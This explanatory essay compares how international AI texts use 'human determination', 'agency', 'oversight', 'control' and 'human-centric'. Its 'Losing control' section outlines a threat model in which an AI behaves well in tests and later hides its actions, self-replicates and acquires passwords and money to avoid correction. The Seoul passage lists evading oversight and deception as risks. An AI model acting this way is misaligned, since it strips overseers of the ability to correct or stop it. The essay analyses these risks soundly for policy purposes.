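The fullest intergovernmental treatment of human determination is in UNESCO's Recommendation, which has a short section called "Human oversight and determination". Under paragraph 35 of the adopted text, governments should ensure that someone can always trace ethical and legal responsibility, at any stage of an AI system's life, to "physical persons or to existing legal entities". Paragraph 36 allows people to rely on AI for efficacy, and even to "cede control in limited contexts", but the decision to cede it remains theirs, and an AI system "can never replace ultimate human responsibility and accountability". The paragraph adds that, as a rule, people should not cede life and death decisions to AI systems.

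The word "determination" appears in the heading of this section of the UNESCO text but not in its two paragraphs. Elsewhere in the text, it clearly means a decision. Paragraph 26 requires "final human determination" for certain grave choices, and paragraph 29 calls for a remedy against "biased algorithmic determination". The second use shows that a machine can also make a determination, so the adjective "human" is needed.

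Paragraph 35 requires someone to answer for the system, but the phrase "existing legal entities" allows this to be an organisation, such as a company or a ministry, rather than an individual. A hospital could therefore be responsible for a diagnosis that no doctor had examined.

The phrase does seem to exclude the AI system itself, and the negotiating record supports this. UNESCO's *Final Report by the Rapporteur of the Intergovernmental Meeting* (2021) records strong consensus for keeping a provision that AI systems should not have legal personality, "to uphold the principle of human oversight and determination". If a court could hold a program liable, its owner could try to shift liability to it. Japan commented that states should leave the question open, because there was no international consensus and it might matter later.

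### How the UNESCO wording grew stronger

The text went through several versions in a little over a year. Twenty-four independent experts wrote the earliest one, which UNESCO (2020) put out for consultation. After receiving more than 50,000 comments, they revised it into UNESCO's *First Draft of the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2020). Governments then commented and negotiated until 25 June 2021, when they settled the text that UNESCO (2021) sent for adoption.

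| Point | Experts' version, May 2020 | First draft, September 2020 | Text approved by states, June 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who makes sure that someone is responsible? | Nobody named: "It should always be possible" | Nobody named: "It must always be possible" | "Member States should ensure" |
| Why do people hand tasks to AI? | They "would have to share control" | They "would have to rely" on it | They "would choose to rely" on it |
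| May AI take life and death decisions? | No specific rule | "Final human determination should apply" | The same rule, and "as a rule" people should not cede them |
| Which other decisions need final human determination? | None | None | Those that are irreversible or difficult to reverse |

The best change is in the first row, where "Member States should ensure" replaces "It must always be possible". "Should" is weaker than "must", but the new wording says who has the duty. The paragraph also now refers to remedy, so that responsibility must be traceable when a person seeks redress.

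Changing "have to" to "choose to" fixed a flaw in the argument. In the draft, people had to rely on AI, yet ceding control was still described as their decision, which it hardly is if they have no alternative.

Some of this happened outside the negotiating room, as UNESCO's secretariat spent January and February 2021 working in written comments from 48 governments on the first draft. On 30 April 2021, the human rights organisation Global Partners Digital was still criticising the draft, in *UNESCO's Draft Recommendation on ethics and AI* (2021), because it required final human determination only for life and death decisions. By 25 June, paragraph 26 also required it for irreversible decisions. In between, governments had spent more than 40 hours over twelve days on the paragraphs from 26 onwards, with over 300 amendments to consider. The rapporteur didn't record who proposed adding irreversible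 decisions.

GPD had wanted a human determination to be required, or at least available, wherever an AI decision seriously affects someone's human rights, such as the sentencing of a convicted offender. For less serious effects, where a human decision might not be feasible, it would have accepted oversight and accountability. The approved wording meets only part of this request. It probably covers sentencing, because years spent in prison can't be given back. It may not cover a wrongly stopped welfare payment, which can be reversed on paper by sending the arrears, even if the family has meanwhile lost its home.

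### The danger behind the word

Most arguments for human oversight start from the premise that machines will sometimes be wrong and a person should be there to catch the errors. Human determination instead addresses the danger that decisions can pass to machines gradually, without anyone having chosen this, until nobody is accountable for them. This can happen even when the machine is right. For example, an official might follow a score from a vendor that only supplied the tool, in a case the minister never saw.

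Suppose a city uses an AI system to pick out unsafe buildings for demolition. If the rule is final human determination, no building comes down until an official orders it. If the rule is human oversight, the official watches the list and can strike buildings off. When the official is unsure about a building and does nothing, it stays up under the first rule but is demolished under the second. If the owner of a demolished building then asks who decided, the official can truthfully answer that they merely didn't object.

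A text that says "oversight" instead of "determination" therefore no longer gives a human the final decision, unless its drafters also require human approval, as the EU did for matches made by remote biometric identification. It is less clear whether the change also means that nobody has to answer for the system. In UNESCO's paragraph 35, the sentence "Human oversight refers thus not only to individual human oversight" comes directly after a statement about attributing responsibility. The "thus" makes sense only if oversight already includes somebody who answers for the system.

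The OECD dealt with answerability separately, in Principle 1.5, which has made AI actors accountable for the "proper functioning" of their systems since 2019. So the 2024 revision dropped the requirement for a human decision but kept most of the responsibility. It didn't keep all of it, because the demolition system could function exactly as its designers intended and still make a decision that the city should never have left to it.

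The OECD's choice is defensible. Final decisions by people are slow and expensive, and often only a formality. The research on automation bias applies as much to people who approve decisions as to people who monitor the system. Oversight is also easier to scale. In a resolution on automated decisions, the Global Privacy Assembly (2025), a worldwide forum of data protection authorities, recognised that the type of oversight required generally depends on the context and on the decision's possible effects.

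But a sliding scale needs a term for its strictest level. GPD's proposal had one, with human determination for the gravest decisions and oversight for the rest, and UNESCO's text does roughly the same. The OECD's text no longer has a term for cases where oversight isn't enough, and calls only for whatever is "appropriate to the context".

"Oversight" is also becoming the usual shorthand. The Public Voice announced a right to a human determination in 2018 at the international conference of privacy commissioners, now the Global Privacy Assembly. In 2025 the commissioners' own resolution was about human oversight. UNESCO's brochure introducing its Recommendation stresses only "the importance of human oversight of AI systems" and does not mention that some decisions are supposed to wait for a person.

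## What do "human agency" and "autonomy" protect?

Human oversight is a job and human agency is a capacity, and they often belong to different people. In the bank example, the loan officer oversees the credit-scoring system, while the applicant needs agency to decide whether to apply, what to disclose and whether to challenge a refusal.

The EU's expert group described this capacity in its 2019 ethics guidelines, which SE-ML's *Inform Users on Machine Learning Usage*, a page of advice for software engineers, quotes. Users should be "able to make informed autonomous decisions regarding AI systems". For this they need the knowledge and tools to understand a system and interact with it "to a satisfactory degree". Where possible, they should also be able to "reasonably self-assess or challenge the system". The group added that AI systems should not represent themselves to users as humans.

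The definition has many qualifiers, and it doesn't separate agency from autonomy because it uses "autonomous" to explain agency. It also covers only users, and the loan applicant might not count as one because they never use the bank's software.

### Article 7 of the Council of Europe's treaty

Article 7 of the treaty has no such limit. It requires each party to have measures, whether new or existing, that respect people's dignity and individual autonomy at every stage of an AI system's life. The article doesn't contain the word "agency", but the explanatory report uses it several times.

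The Council of Europe's report defines agency, in a passage about democracy, as the capacity to form an opinion and act on it. It pairs agency with *influence*, the capacity to affect decisions that others make on one's behalf. A voter who believes a forged video of a candidate has lost some agency, and a voter whose ballot nobody counts has lost influence. The report suggests measures against disinformation and foreign interference in elections. A stop button wouldn't help the voter who believed the video, because that voter isn't operating an AI system and may not know that one was involved.

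The drafters used "autonomy" to mean that people can make choices without coercion and live their lives freely. For AI, they also said autonomy requires that individuals "have control over the use and impact" of the technology in their lives. This gives control to the person affected by the AI, so read literally, it would let a tenant veto a landlord's screening software.

The treaty doesn't go nearly that far. Article 7 requires measures "to respect" autonomy, and the drafters' commentary on it mentions no right to refuse an AI system. The drafters deliberately kept this and the neighbouring principles general so that governments could apply them flexibly as circumstances changed. They also stated that the treaty creates no new human rights. A tenant who wanted to avoid the software would need a right to do so under some other law.

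### Four dangers

An AI system can undermine human agency even when it does exactly what its maker wanted. Arguments for oversight usually start from a different worry, that the system will get something wrong.

The treaty's drafters thought it particularly appropriate to mention autonomy because AI systems have a capacity for "imitation and manipulation". They also objected to reducing people to "mere data points", and to treating AI systems as human in a way that interferes with human dignity. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) address the fourth danger, dependence, covering both overreliance on AI and emotional attachment to it. The examples in the table are invented.

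| Danger | Example | Nearest rule in the EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulation | A shopping assistant learns that a customer spends more when anxious, and makes the customer anxious | The ban on harmful manipulation in Article 5 |
| Imitation | A caller confides in a helpline without realising that the voice is synthetic | The duty to inform people in Article 50 |
| Dependence | A user of a companion app stops seeing friends | Periodic reminders, under the Commission's guidance on Article 50 |
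| Reduction to data points | An employer ranks staff by typing speed and never speaks to them | No close match, though Article 5 bans some social scoring |

The last danger differs from the first three, which all affect what a person thinks or chooses. An employer who looks only at typing speed has no interest in what the staff think. This may be why the treaty's drafters discussed this danger under dignity as well as agency.

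### The ban on manipulation

The Commission gives the protection of autonomy as a purpose of both the manipulation ban in Article 5 of the AI Act and the duty to inform in Article 50, but neither provision contains the words "agency" or "autonomy". In each case the legislators replaced the abstract noun with something an authority could investigate.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* break the manipulation ban into four conditions, all of which must hold:

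1. Someone places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system deploys subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The techniques aim to distort people's behaviour materially, or have that effect, by "appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision". As a result, people decide something that they would not otherwise have decided.
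4. The distorted behaviour causes significant harm to somebody, or is reasonably likely to.

The third condition is close to the expert group's "informed autonomous decisions", but it is part of a binding law. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the Commission first proposed to ban only subliminal techniques, and the final text added manipulative and deceptive ones after amendments from the European Parliament. The change matters because people can notice that a system is trying to influence them and still be unable to resist.

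Under the European Commission's guidelines, the ban can cover a manipulative system even if its provider didn't intend the manipulation. The system might have picked up manipulative techniques from its training data, or learned them because they earned it better ratings from the people who scored its answers. But if the manipulation is merely incidental, a provider that has taken appropriate preventive measures probably isn't breaching the ban.

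The fourth condition excludes many cases. If the shopping assistant frightens a customer into spending an extra €30, it has interfered with the customer's autonomy, but the harm is hardly significant. The ban might well apply if it pushes a compulsive gambler into ruinous debt. Article 5 protects people from losing their autonomy only where this is likely to cause significant harm.

The Commission interprets the ban narrowly, partly because it carries the Act's highest fines, of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Lawful persuasion is still allowed. The bans have applied since 2 February 2025, as the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur confirms in *Prohibited practices*.

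### The duty to tell people

The first of several transparency duties in Article 50 covers systems that interact directly with people, such as chatbots. Providers must design them so that people know they are dealing with AI by the time the interaction begins. This duty has applied since 2 August 2026, including to systems already on the market, and providers that breach it can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. Anyone with grounds to suspect a breach can complain to the authorities.

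Under the European Commission's non-binding guidelines, one prominent notice before the first interaction is usually enough to tell people that they are interacting with an AI system. Providers will probably need to repeat the notice in companion apps and in systems that deal with children or give financial or health advice. A sentence in the terms and conditions is not enough, and neither is a vague reference to an "assistant" or a statement that "this system uses LLMs" (large language models, the technology behind most chatbots).

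Providers don't have to tell people that they are interacting with an AI system where this is obvious to a reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect person. The Commission would limit this exception to cases where there is "almost no doubt left". A code-review chatbot available only to professional developers qualifies, but a robot pet that closely resembles a real animal doesn't. A separate exception covers systems that the law authorises for detecting or investigating crime, so providers don't have to disclose that an undercover agent is an AI.

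In EU law, the main duties that protect agency already apply, while the oversight duties for high-risk systems do not. The Act is stricter on this point than Article 15 of the Council of Europe's treaty, which requires its parties only to make an effort.

But a notice informs people without necessarily giving them agency. Someone can know that a companion is a program and still be unable to give it up. The Commission acknowledges that labelled chatbots and deep fakes may still distort people's behaviour, and says that the manipulation ban could apply in some of those cases.

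The duty also doesn't cover some systems that shape opinions. The Commission doesn't regard recommender systems, which choose the posts and videos in a person's feed, as interacting directly with people, so providers don't have to announce them under this part of Article 50. If agency is the capacity to form an opinion, years of news chosen by a recommender system may well affect it more than a five-minute chat with a customer-service bot. A separate EU law, the Digital Services Act, does require online platforms to explain the main criteria by which they rank content.

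### How would anyone prove a breach?

Except in a gross case, it would be hard to prove that a government had broken a bare duty to respect agency. If a tenth of the adults in a country that had ratified the treaty started taking voting advice from a chatbot, they might lose some capacity to form their own opinions, or they might become better informed. To show that the government had neglected Article 7, a critic would need a way to measure the loss and a point at which it became unacceptable, and the treaty provides neither.

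Researchers don't agree on what to measure, either. *Protecting and Promoting Human Agency in Education* (Viberg, Cukurova and colleagues, 2026) reports on a June 2025 workshop in Germany where researchers from several disciplines discussed AI in schools and universities. The paper defines agency as a capacity to act intentionally, make informed choices, have meaningful control and influence events. The Council of Europe's drafters treated influence as separate from agency. So if a pupil understands a decision and objects to it, but the school ignores them, the pupil has agency under the drafters' definition and arguably lacks it under the paper's.

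According to one line of research at the workshop, agency emerges from relations among people, tools and institutions, and may not be located solely in the individual. If so, agency is even harder to measure, because testing a pupil alone could miss much of it. Participants still saw value in benchmarks for AI's effect on agency, which suggests they didn't think the existing ones were good enough.

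People can also give up their agency without anyone taking it. Viberg and colleagues mention students who submit AI-generated work without examining it and teachers who use an AI-generated lesson plan uncritically. The software's provider may have told both groups exactly what they were using, so it is hard to say who would have breached a duty to respect their agency.

Article 50 of the AI Act largely avoids the problem, because an inspector can open a chatbot and check whether the notice is there without judging anyone's state of mind. The problem is greater under Article 5, where someone must work out what a person would have decided without the manipulation. The Commission suggests drawing on EU consumer law, under which an authority needs to show only that a practice is *likely* to affect consumers' decisions, not that it did. That would make the ban easier to enforce, though the authority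 must still establish that significant harm was at least reasonably likely.

A court could still use Article 7 to interpret a more precise right, such as the right to privacy, in a case about AI, but the article would be a weak basis for a case on its own.

### When oversight reduces agency

The workshop participants treated human oversight as one of four sources of agency in education. A teacher who can overrule an AI tutor, for example, can stop it from teaching pupils something false. The other three sources were AI that complements people instead of replacing them, the skills to use AI critically, and the collective design of systems and practices.

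But participants also thought that oversight could constrain agency if it led to excessive monitoring or rigid frameworks. For example, to check how an AI system behaves, a school may have to collect a lot of data about the pupils who use it.

Suppose an AI tutor stores every conversation and the teacher reads them all. The teacher will catch a wrong explanation of fractions. But a pupil who knows the teacher is reading may stop asking questions that seem stupid, and being able to ask them is one of the better reasons to have an AI tutor. The pupil then has less freedom to think aloud, even though the teacher has done the job properly.

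This evidence is the judgment of a group of researchers, who did not measure the effect on pupils. The effect is still plausible, and it would apply equally to an employer who reads staff members' conversations with an AI assistant. Participants also saw that the effect could run the other way, with *less* oversight leading to more agency. If AI wrote routine feedback without a teacher checking it, the teacher could spend the time helping pupils use the feedback. The participants concluded that oversight is necessary for agency but doesn't guarantee it.

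A defender of the phrase "human agency and oversight" can reply that it has two nouns for this reason. In the passage of the 2019 guidelines that PANELFIT's *Human agency and oversight* quotes, the expert group wanted AI systems to support "the user's agency" and "allow for human oversight". On this reading, the phrase gives two people different protections. The pupil keeps some freedom to think and choose, and the teacher can still correct the machine. The school could read every conversation and still comply with a text that contained only "oversight", while perhaps nobody would check the fractions if the text mentioned only "agency".

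This is a good argument for keeping both words, but it doesn't settle whether the school should read the conversations. The OECD adopted the pair in 2024 without ranking the two protections. To answer the question, drafters would have to add a rule, for instance that teachers may read a sample of conversations with the names removed.

The user and the overseer are sometimes the same person. Someone who asks an AI agent to book a holiday is its user and probably its only overseer. The Commission's guidelines on Article 50 partly reflect this, because under them an agent should identify itself to the person instructing it at key steps, such as when it asks for authorisation. It should also tell outsiders whom it is acting for.

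Even a professional overseer needs agency. In a footnote, the treaty's drafters noted an "important link" between human oversight and human agency but didn't explain it. Research on automation bias suggests what the link may be. The radiologists who accepted a machine's wrong suggestions had the authority to reject them, but at that moment they lacked the independent judgment that the expert group wanted users to have.

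## What does "human control" commit a government to?

"Control" sounds like the strongest of these words. An overseer may do little more than watch, and a person with agency may have no power over the machine, but a person in control can direct or stop it. The value of a promise of "human control" depends on what the person controls. Governments have used the phrase for control over a single decision to use force, a single AI system and AI as a whole.

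The narrowest commitment to human control, which covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, is also the clearest. In Lima in November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden’s Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). It was the first time the two countries had made this statement, according to the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024). The statement is not a treaty, and it doesn't specify who must decide or how anyone could check. But it identifies a specific decision, so a machine launching a nuclear missile without a human order would clearly breach it. Commitments about force in general are harder to apply. Bode (2025), in *Emerging Norms around Military Applications of AI*, finds that states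 widely accept human control over the use of force as a principle, but that the quality of control it requires is unclear, despite years of talks about "meaningful human control". For example, the crew of an air defence system may be in or on the loop and still have only a couple of seconds to decide whether to fire.

Civil texts rarely reserve one named decision to people in this way. The OECD's 2024 clause on overriding and decommissioning at least applies to individual systems, so an inspector could ask a hospital who can shut down its triage program, and how. Most civil promises of human control are about "AI" in general, which gives an inspector no specific system to check.

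### China's clause and its successors

China urged human control of AI at the UN Security Council in July 2023, according to ETO AGORA's *2023 Remarks by Ambassador Zhang at the UNSC Briefing on AI* (2023). Three months later, the *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs stated that "R&D entities" (organisations that research and develop AI) should "ensure that AI always remains under human control". They should also make AI more explainable and predictable, and build systems that people can review, monitor and trace.

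This clause is stricter than it first appears. It specifies who has the duty, requires a result, and has no qualifier. The OECD's safeguards need only be "appropriate to the context", but under this clause a Chinese laboratory that couldn't stop its own system, even outside working hours, would plainly fall short. It would face no penalty under the Initiative, however, which is a list of things that China "would like to suggest" to the world.

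Later Chinese texts worded the clause differently. The Shanghai Foreign Affairs Office's *Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance* (2024) refers to "controllability" and to "human decision-making and supervision", but it requires the latter only when AI is used to prevent the risks of AI, not for AI in general. A company that used one model to monitor another would therefore need people to supervise the arrangement and make the decisions. This is a sensible rule for a problem that the 2023 text ignored.

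A year later, an English translation of Xinhua's *China’s Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) did not contain the phrase "human control". It used "controllability" twice, both times in a list of goals. Premier Li Qiang still told the conference that released the plan that AI "should be under human control", according to Pandaily's *China Proposes “World AI Cooperation Organization” at WAIC 2025* (2025), so the omission does not show that the government had changed its mind.

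The phrase appeared again in July 2026, at the next of these annual conferences in Shanghai. Xi (2026), in *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*, called for laws, technological monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems to ensure that AI is "always under human control". The conference's closing text, Jiemian's *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026), lists nearly the same measures. The table compares the statement's wording with that of 2023.

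| Question | Initiative, October 2023 | Chair's Statement, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must act? | "R&D entities" | "We" |
| How strong is the verb? | "should … ensure" | "should … ensure" |
| What must they do? | Keep AI "under human control" | The same |
| When does the duty apply? | "always" | "always" |
| Which qualifiers loosen it? | None | None |

Only the first row has changed, but the change is important. The duty fell on developers in 2023 and now falls on "we". Because this is a chair's statement about a meeting of officials, business leaders and scholars, "we" could mean the Chinese hosts, the governments that attended or everyone at the meeting.

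The statement's next two points are more practical. One is that leading AI companies should equip large language models with "necessary guardrails". The other is that AI agents "must operate with clearly defined decision-making authority and behavioral boundaries", and with ways to trace what they do and warn of risks. The point about agents doesn't contain the word "control", but a company would know to start complying by writing down what the agent may decide.

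The conference also launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, an intergovernmental body based in Shanghai. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that twenty-nine countries signed the founding agreement. The body's fundamental principles, listed in the chair's statement, include respect for sovereignty, equality and multilateralism, but not human control. China's new action plan for AI co-operation, issued at the same conference, has eight areas. Tanner and colleagues note that security governance is one of them, but *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (Shanghai Municipal Government, 2026) lists first the measures on the supply of data, computing power and open-source development.

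### Whose control?

A government can keep AI "under human control" by putting its own officials in control, since ministers and censors are human.

This reading has some basis in Chinese usage. In DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of expert comments on the 2026 conference, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies writes that "controllability" has long been a theme of Chinese AI policy. Officials use "control" to mean widely different things, which can include political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology.

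Suppose a ministry orders a chatbot's developer to block all answers about a strike, and the developer does so within the hour. The chatbot is firmly under human control, but its users have lost some of their capacity to form an opinion, which "human agency" should protect. The two terms can therefore conflict, and a text that contains only "control" gives users no basis for objecting to the ministry's order.

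Other parts of the 2023 Initiative fit a state-centred reading, but they don't show that the control clause itself was about the state. In those parts, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs opposes using AI to manipulate public opinion or to intervene in other countries' "social systems and social order", and calls for providers to obey the laws of the countries they serve. The ministry addressed the control clause to developers and put it beside explainability and predictability, which are engineering aims. Arcesati also points to an essay published in the Communist Party's leading theory journal the day before Xi's speech. It suggests a broader idea of human control that includes preserving human judgment and power, which is closer to what European drafters mean by agency.

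In the same Initiative, China also calls for AI technologies to be available to the public on open-source terms, which creates a different difficulty. Once a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy, and the developer cannot switch the copies off. Whoever runs a copy may well control it, but the "R&D entity" can no longer ensure this. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China, another contributor to the DigiChina collection, notes that releasing such models becomes riskier as they grow more powerful. Xi nevertheless reaffirmed China's support for open source in the same speech in which he promised control.

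### Losing control

Xi's speech also called for constantly refined measures "to forestall loss of control", a phrase that is harder to read as a claim about state power. According to Arcesati, this is Xi's first known mention of loss of control as a risk specific to AI, though Xi had raised the subject in January when discussing future technologies generally.

In the theory behind the phrase, an AI system may end up pursuing an aim its developers didn't intend, because they train it on examples and feedback instead of writing out its aims line by line. If it is capable enough, it can work out that people would correct it or switch it off if they noticed, which would stop it from achieving that aim. So it behaves well in tests. Once in use, it hides what it is doing, copies itself to other computers or acquires passwords and money, and by the time anyone tries to stop it, they can't. The system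 needs an aim that conflicts with correction, the skill to avoid correction and enough access to the outside world to use that skill, but it doesn't need to be conscious or hate anyone.

People might also lose control to a system that doesn't resist. The 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report, an assessment by independent experts that governments commissioned after the first AI summit, called this "passive" loss of control. This happens when people hand over important decisions to systems too fast or complex to follow, or trust them so much that they stop checking.

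The 2026 edition, published in February, defines loss of control as a situation in which one or more general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. The mention of cost is useful because an off switch can be too damaging to use. If a power company could shut down its AI dispatcher only by blacking out the country for a week, its managers could still truthfully claim that the system was "under human control". But if the dispatcher began to misbehave, they would probably already have lost control of it under this definition.

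In February 2026 the experts judged that AI systems showed early signs of the relevant capabilities, but not at a level that would enable loss of control. They also reported wide disagreement about how likely loss of control is. Models had become better at distinguishing tests from real use, which makes good behaviour in a test weaker evidence of how they will behave in real use.

The judgment about capabilities may also have quickly become outdated. According to Tanner and colleagues' summary, the UN's new scientific panel on AI reported in July 2026 that the software tasks AI agents can handle were doubling in size roughly every four to seven months, while reliable methods of control lagged behind. At that rate, the tasks would grow to about three to six times their size in the ten months from February to December. Skill at long software tasks isn't the same as skill at escaping supervision,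 but an agent would need a lot of that software skill to escape.

It is uncertain whether China's leaders have this theory in mind. Arcesati thinks it isn't yet clear that they worry about alignment (making an AI system's aims match what people intend) the way safety researchers do. In the same DigiChina collection, Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group sees a "subtle but meaningful" shift. Lu says officials treated the safety of the underlying models as a distant concern while Chinese models lagged, but discuss it more now that those models are near the frontier. Lu adds that China still imposes only modest requirements on such models.

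### From Bletchley to New Delhi

The AI summits began with loss of control as a central concern. In November 2023, the EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, which attributes "substantial risks" to deliberate misuse or to "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". The phrase about control is recognisably a diplomatic wording of the theory described above.

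However, the sentence commits governments to almost nothing, because its subject is the risks and its verb is "may arise". Governments agreed to work together on understanding such risks and on policies to address them, but none undertook to keep any system under control. The declaration's phrase for what people should do about AI systems is "appropriate human oversight", which appears in a list of about a dozen issues that need attention.

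The ministers who met in Seoul in May 2024 came closer than the drafters at Bletchley to describing what losing control would look like, although they replaced "control" with "oversight". They recognised that severe risks could come from a model's capability or propensity "to evade human oversight", and gave examples, such as getting round safeguards, deceiving people, or replicating without explicit human approval. An evaluator can test for these behaviours, for example by putting a model in a sealed environment, giving it the means to copy itself and seeing whether it does.

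They also planned to work on thresholds, the levels at which a model's risk would be severe unless reduced, and to develop proposals before the next summit. Twenty-seven countries and the EU signed. China did not, though its own Initiative had called seven months earlier for AI to remain "always" under human control.

The next summit, in Paris in February 2025, produced no such thresholds. Its statement calls for AI that is "human-centric", safe and trustworthy, and deals at length with access, jobs and energy, but has no clause on human control or on systems that evade oversight. China signed it, while the United States and Britain refused. All three signed the New Delhi declaration of February 2026, along with dozens of other countries, but it doesn't commit governments to human control either. It concentrates on access to AI, economic growth and skills, and relies largely on voluntary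 industry measures and technical solutions for security and trust.

So the text with the most exact wording had the fewest signatories. The hosts' choice of agenda is a simpler explanation than governments being willing to sign a promise about control only if it is vague. Britain had called an AI Safety Summit, while France called an Action Summit and India an Impact Summit. The International AI Safety Report kept the subject at the summits, but governments don't commit themselves to anything by receiving a report.

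### The UN dialogue

In July 2026 the UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva, open to all member states. The General Assembly had set the agenda, and the UN lists the relevant item as "transparency, accountability and robust human oversight", with no mention of control.

During six months of consultations beforehand, participants sent in more than 1,500 written submissions. Human oversight scored highly in them, according to Tanner and colleagues. Governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, meaning help for countries that lack the computers, data and skills to develop or govern AI. Most other groups put safety first.

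The meeting did not end in a negotiated declaration. The two co-chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, published an 18-page summary on 8 September, as Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) describes. They saw "emerging convergence" in four areas, which UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* sets out:

- AI's promise for development, weighed against its risks;
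- the divides between countries in infrastructure and skills;
- human rights, and in particular the protection of children;
- the need for international co-operation.

Neither human control nor human oversight is among the four, even though oversight was on the agenda. A co-chairs' summary is weak evidence of what any one government thinks, and states that care about oversight could reasonably regard it as part of human rights. But the absence does fit governments' statements. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), an analysis by three legal scholars, found that the statement of the Group of 77 and China, a large bloc of developing countries, did not refer to human rights, dignity or freedom, while the EU, Australia and Uruguay wanted AI to be human-centric and grounded in human rights law. It concluded that basic governance principles would not supply a common understanding, and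 that universal access to the technology was a more promising theme.

A second session will take place in New York in May 2027. The Center on International Cooperation expects the new co-chairs to work there towards common understandings on priorities.

### What would count as a breach?

Suppose a government has signed a text saying that AI "always remains under human control", the strongest civil wording available. The power company's AI dispatcher then starts making decisions that the company's engineers can't explain. They can still shut it down, but doing so would cause a blackout. Has the government broken its promise?

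The text doesn't settle the matter, because it doesn't specify who must be in control, by what mechanism, or how quickly and at what cost people must be able to stop the system. The person in control might be an engineer at the power company, the developer abroad or a minister with emergency powers. The mechanism might be an off switch, a limit on what the dispatcher may do without permission, or a law that lets the state seize the equipment. The government could choose the easiest answer to each question and report that it had complied.

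A government that promises "human control" would clearly be in breach only if a system escaped everyone's power to stop it, and by then the promise would have failed in its purpose. The Lima statement on nuclear weapons is better because it covers a specific decision, whether to use nuclear weapons, so officials can check in peacetime whether any launch procedure would let a machine make that decision.

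A defender of the wording can reply that governments often agree on an aim before anyone knows how to measure it. In the 1992 climate convention, they agreed to prevent "dangerous" human interference with the climate without setting a temperature limit or a date. They didn't put temperature limits into a treaty until the Paris Agreement of 2015. This argument is stronger for AI than for many other subjects, because reliable methods of control lag behind the systems, and a technical standard written too early might require developers to install a safeguard that doesn't work. An agreed aim also gives critics something to quote, so a country that signed up to human control would at least find it awkward to defend a system that nobody could stop.

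But the climate convention required governments to report their emissions and to keep meeting, which gave them a way to turn its aim into numbers. The Chinese initiatives and the summit declarations contain no comparable duty to report on how AI remains under control, and Tanner and colleagues note that the UN dialogue has a mandate to meet only once more. Talks between the United States and China might help. In July 2026 the two governments were preparing their first official AI talks under President Donald Trump, according to DW, and Lu thinks AI safety is one of the few subjects on which their interests may be starting to overlap.

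None of the civil texts that promise human control sets a technical standard for it. The texts that come closest don't use the phrase. The Seoul ministers described behaviours to test for, and the OECD called for mechanisms to override or decommission a dangerous system, but neither set a level at which someone must act. The EU has gone furthest, in its voluntary 2025 code of practice for developers of general-purpose models. The code lists loss of control among four risks that developers of the most advanced models must always assess, and defines it by whether people can reliably direct, modify or shut down the model. Developers who sign must decide in advance how much risk they will accept and hold back any model that exceeds that level, but the code leaves the choice of level to them.

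## Does "human-centric" impose any duty?

An AI system can be transparent and under competent human control and still serve a bad purpose. Suppose a supermarket chain uses AI to plan shifts and tells it to keep every worker just below the hours needed to qualify for sick pay. The system does this without error. A manager checks each rota, the staff know that software wrote it, and head office can switch it off at any time. Oversight doesn't help the workers, because the overseer wants to keep their hours below the threshold.

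Drafters use "human-centric" to guard against people building AI for the wrong ends. The EU's expert group gave one of the few definitions of the term in its 2019 guidelines, which describe an approach that "strives to ensure that human values are central" to the way people develop, deploy, use and monitor AI. This doesn't settle much about the supermarket, because the low prices that shoppers value and the sick pay that staff value both count as human values.

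### Where the phrase appears

None of the texts below has the phrase in its title, and only the OECD's attaches it to a defined group that should act.

| Text | Where the phrase appears | What it describes | Who must act on it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (2024) | Purpose clause in Article 1, and preamble | The AI whose uptake the Act promotes | Nobody |
| General Assembly resolution 78/265 (2024) | Preamble | Systems that count as "safe, secure and trustworthy" | Nobody |
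| Council of Europe treaty (2024) | Explanatory report on Article 7, not the treaty | Regulation and governance | Nobody |
| OECD Recommendation (revised 2024) | Preamble and Principle 1.2 | An approach to AI, and a set of values | "AI actors", in Principle 1.2 |
| China's Global AI Governance Initiative (2023) | First proposal, as "people-centered" | An approach to developing AI | "We" |

The phrase appears most prominently in the AI Act. According to the European Commission's *Article 1* page, the Act's purposes are to improve the internal market and "promote the uptake of human-centric and trustworthy" AI, while protecting health, safety and fundamental rights and supporting innovation. "Uptake" refers to how many people buy and use such systems. The sentence doesn't require providers to make systems human-centric or forbid anyone to sell ones that aren't. The Act's bans and requirements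 are in later articles that name the provider or the deployer.

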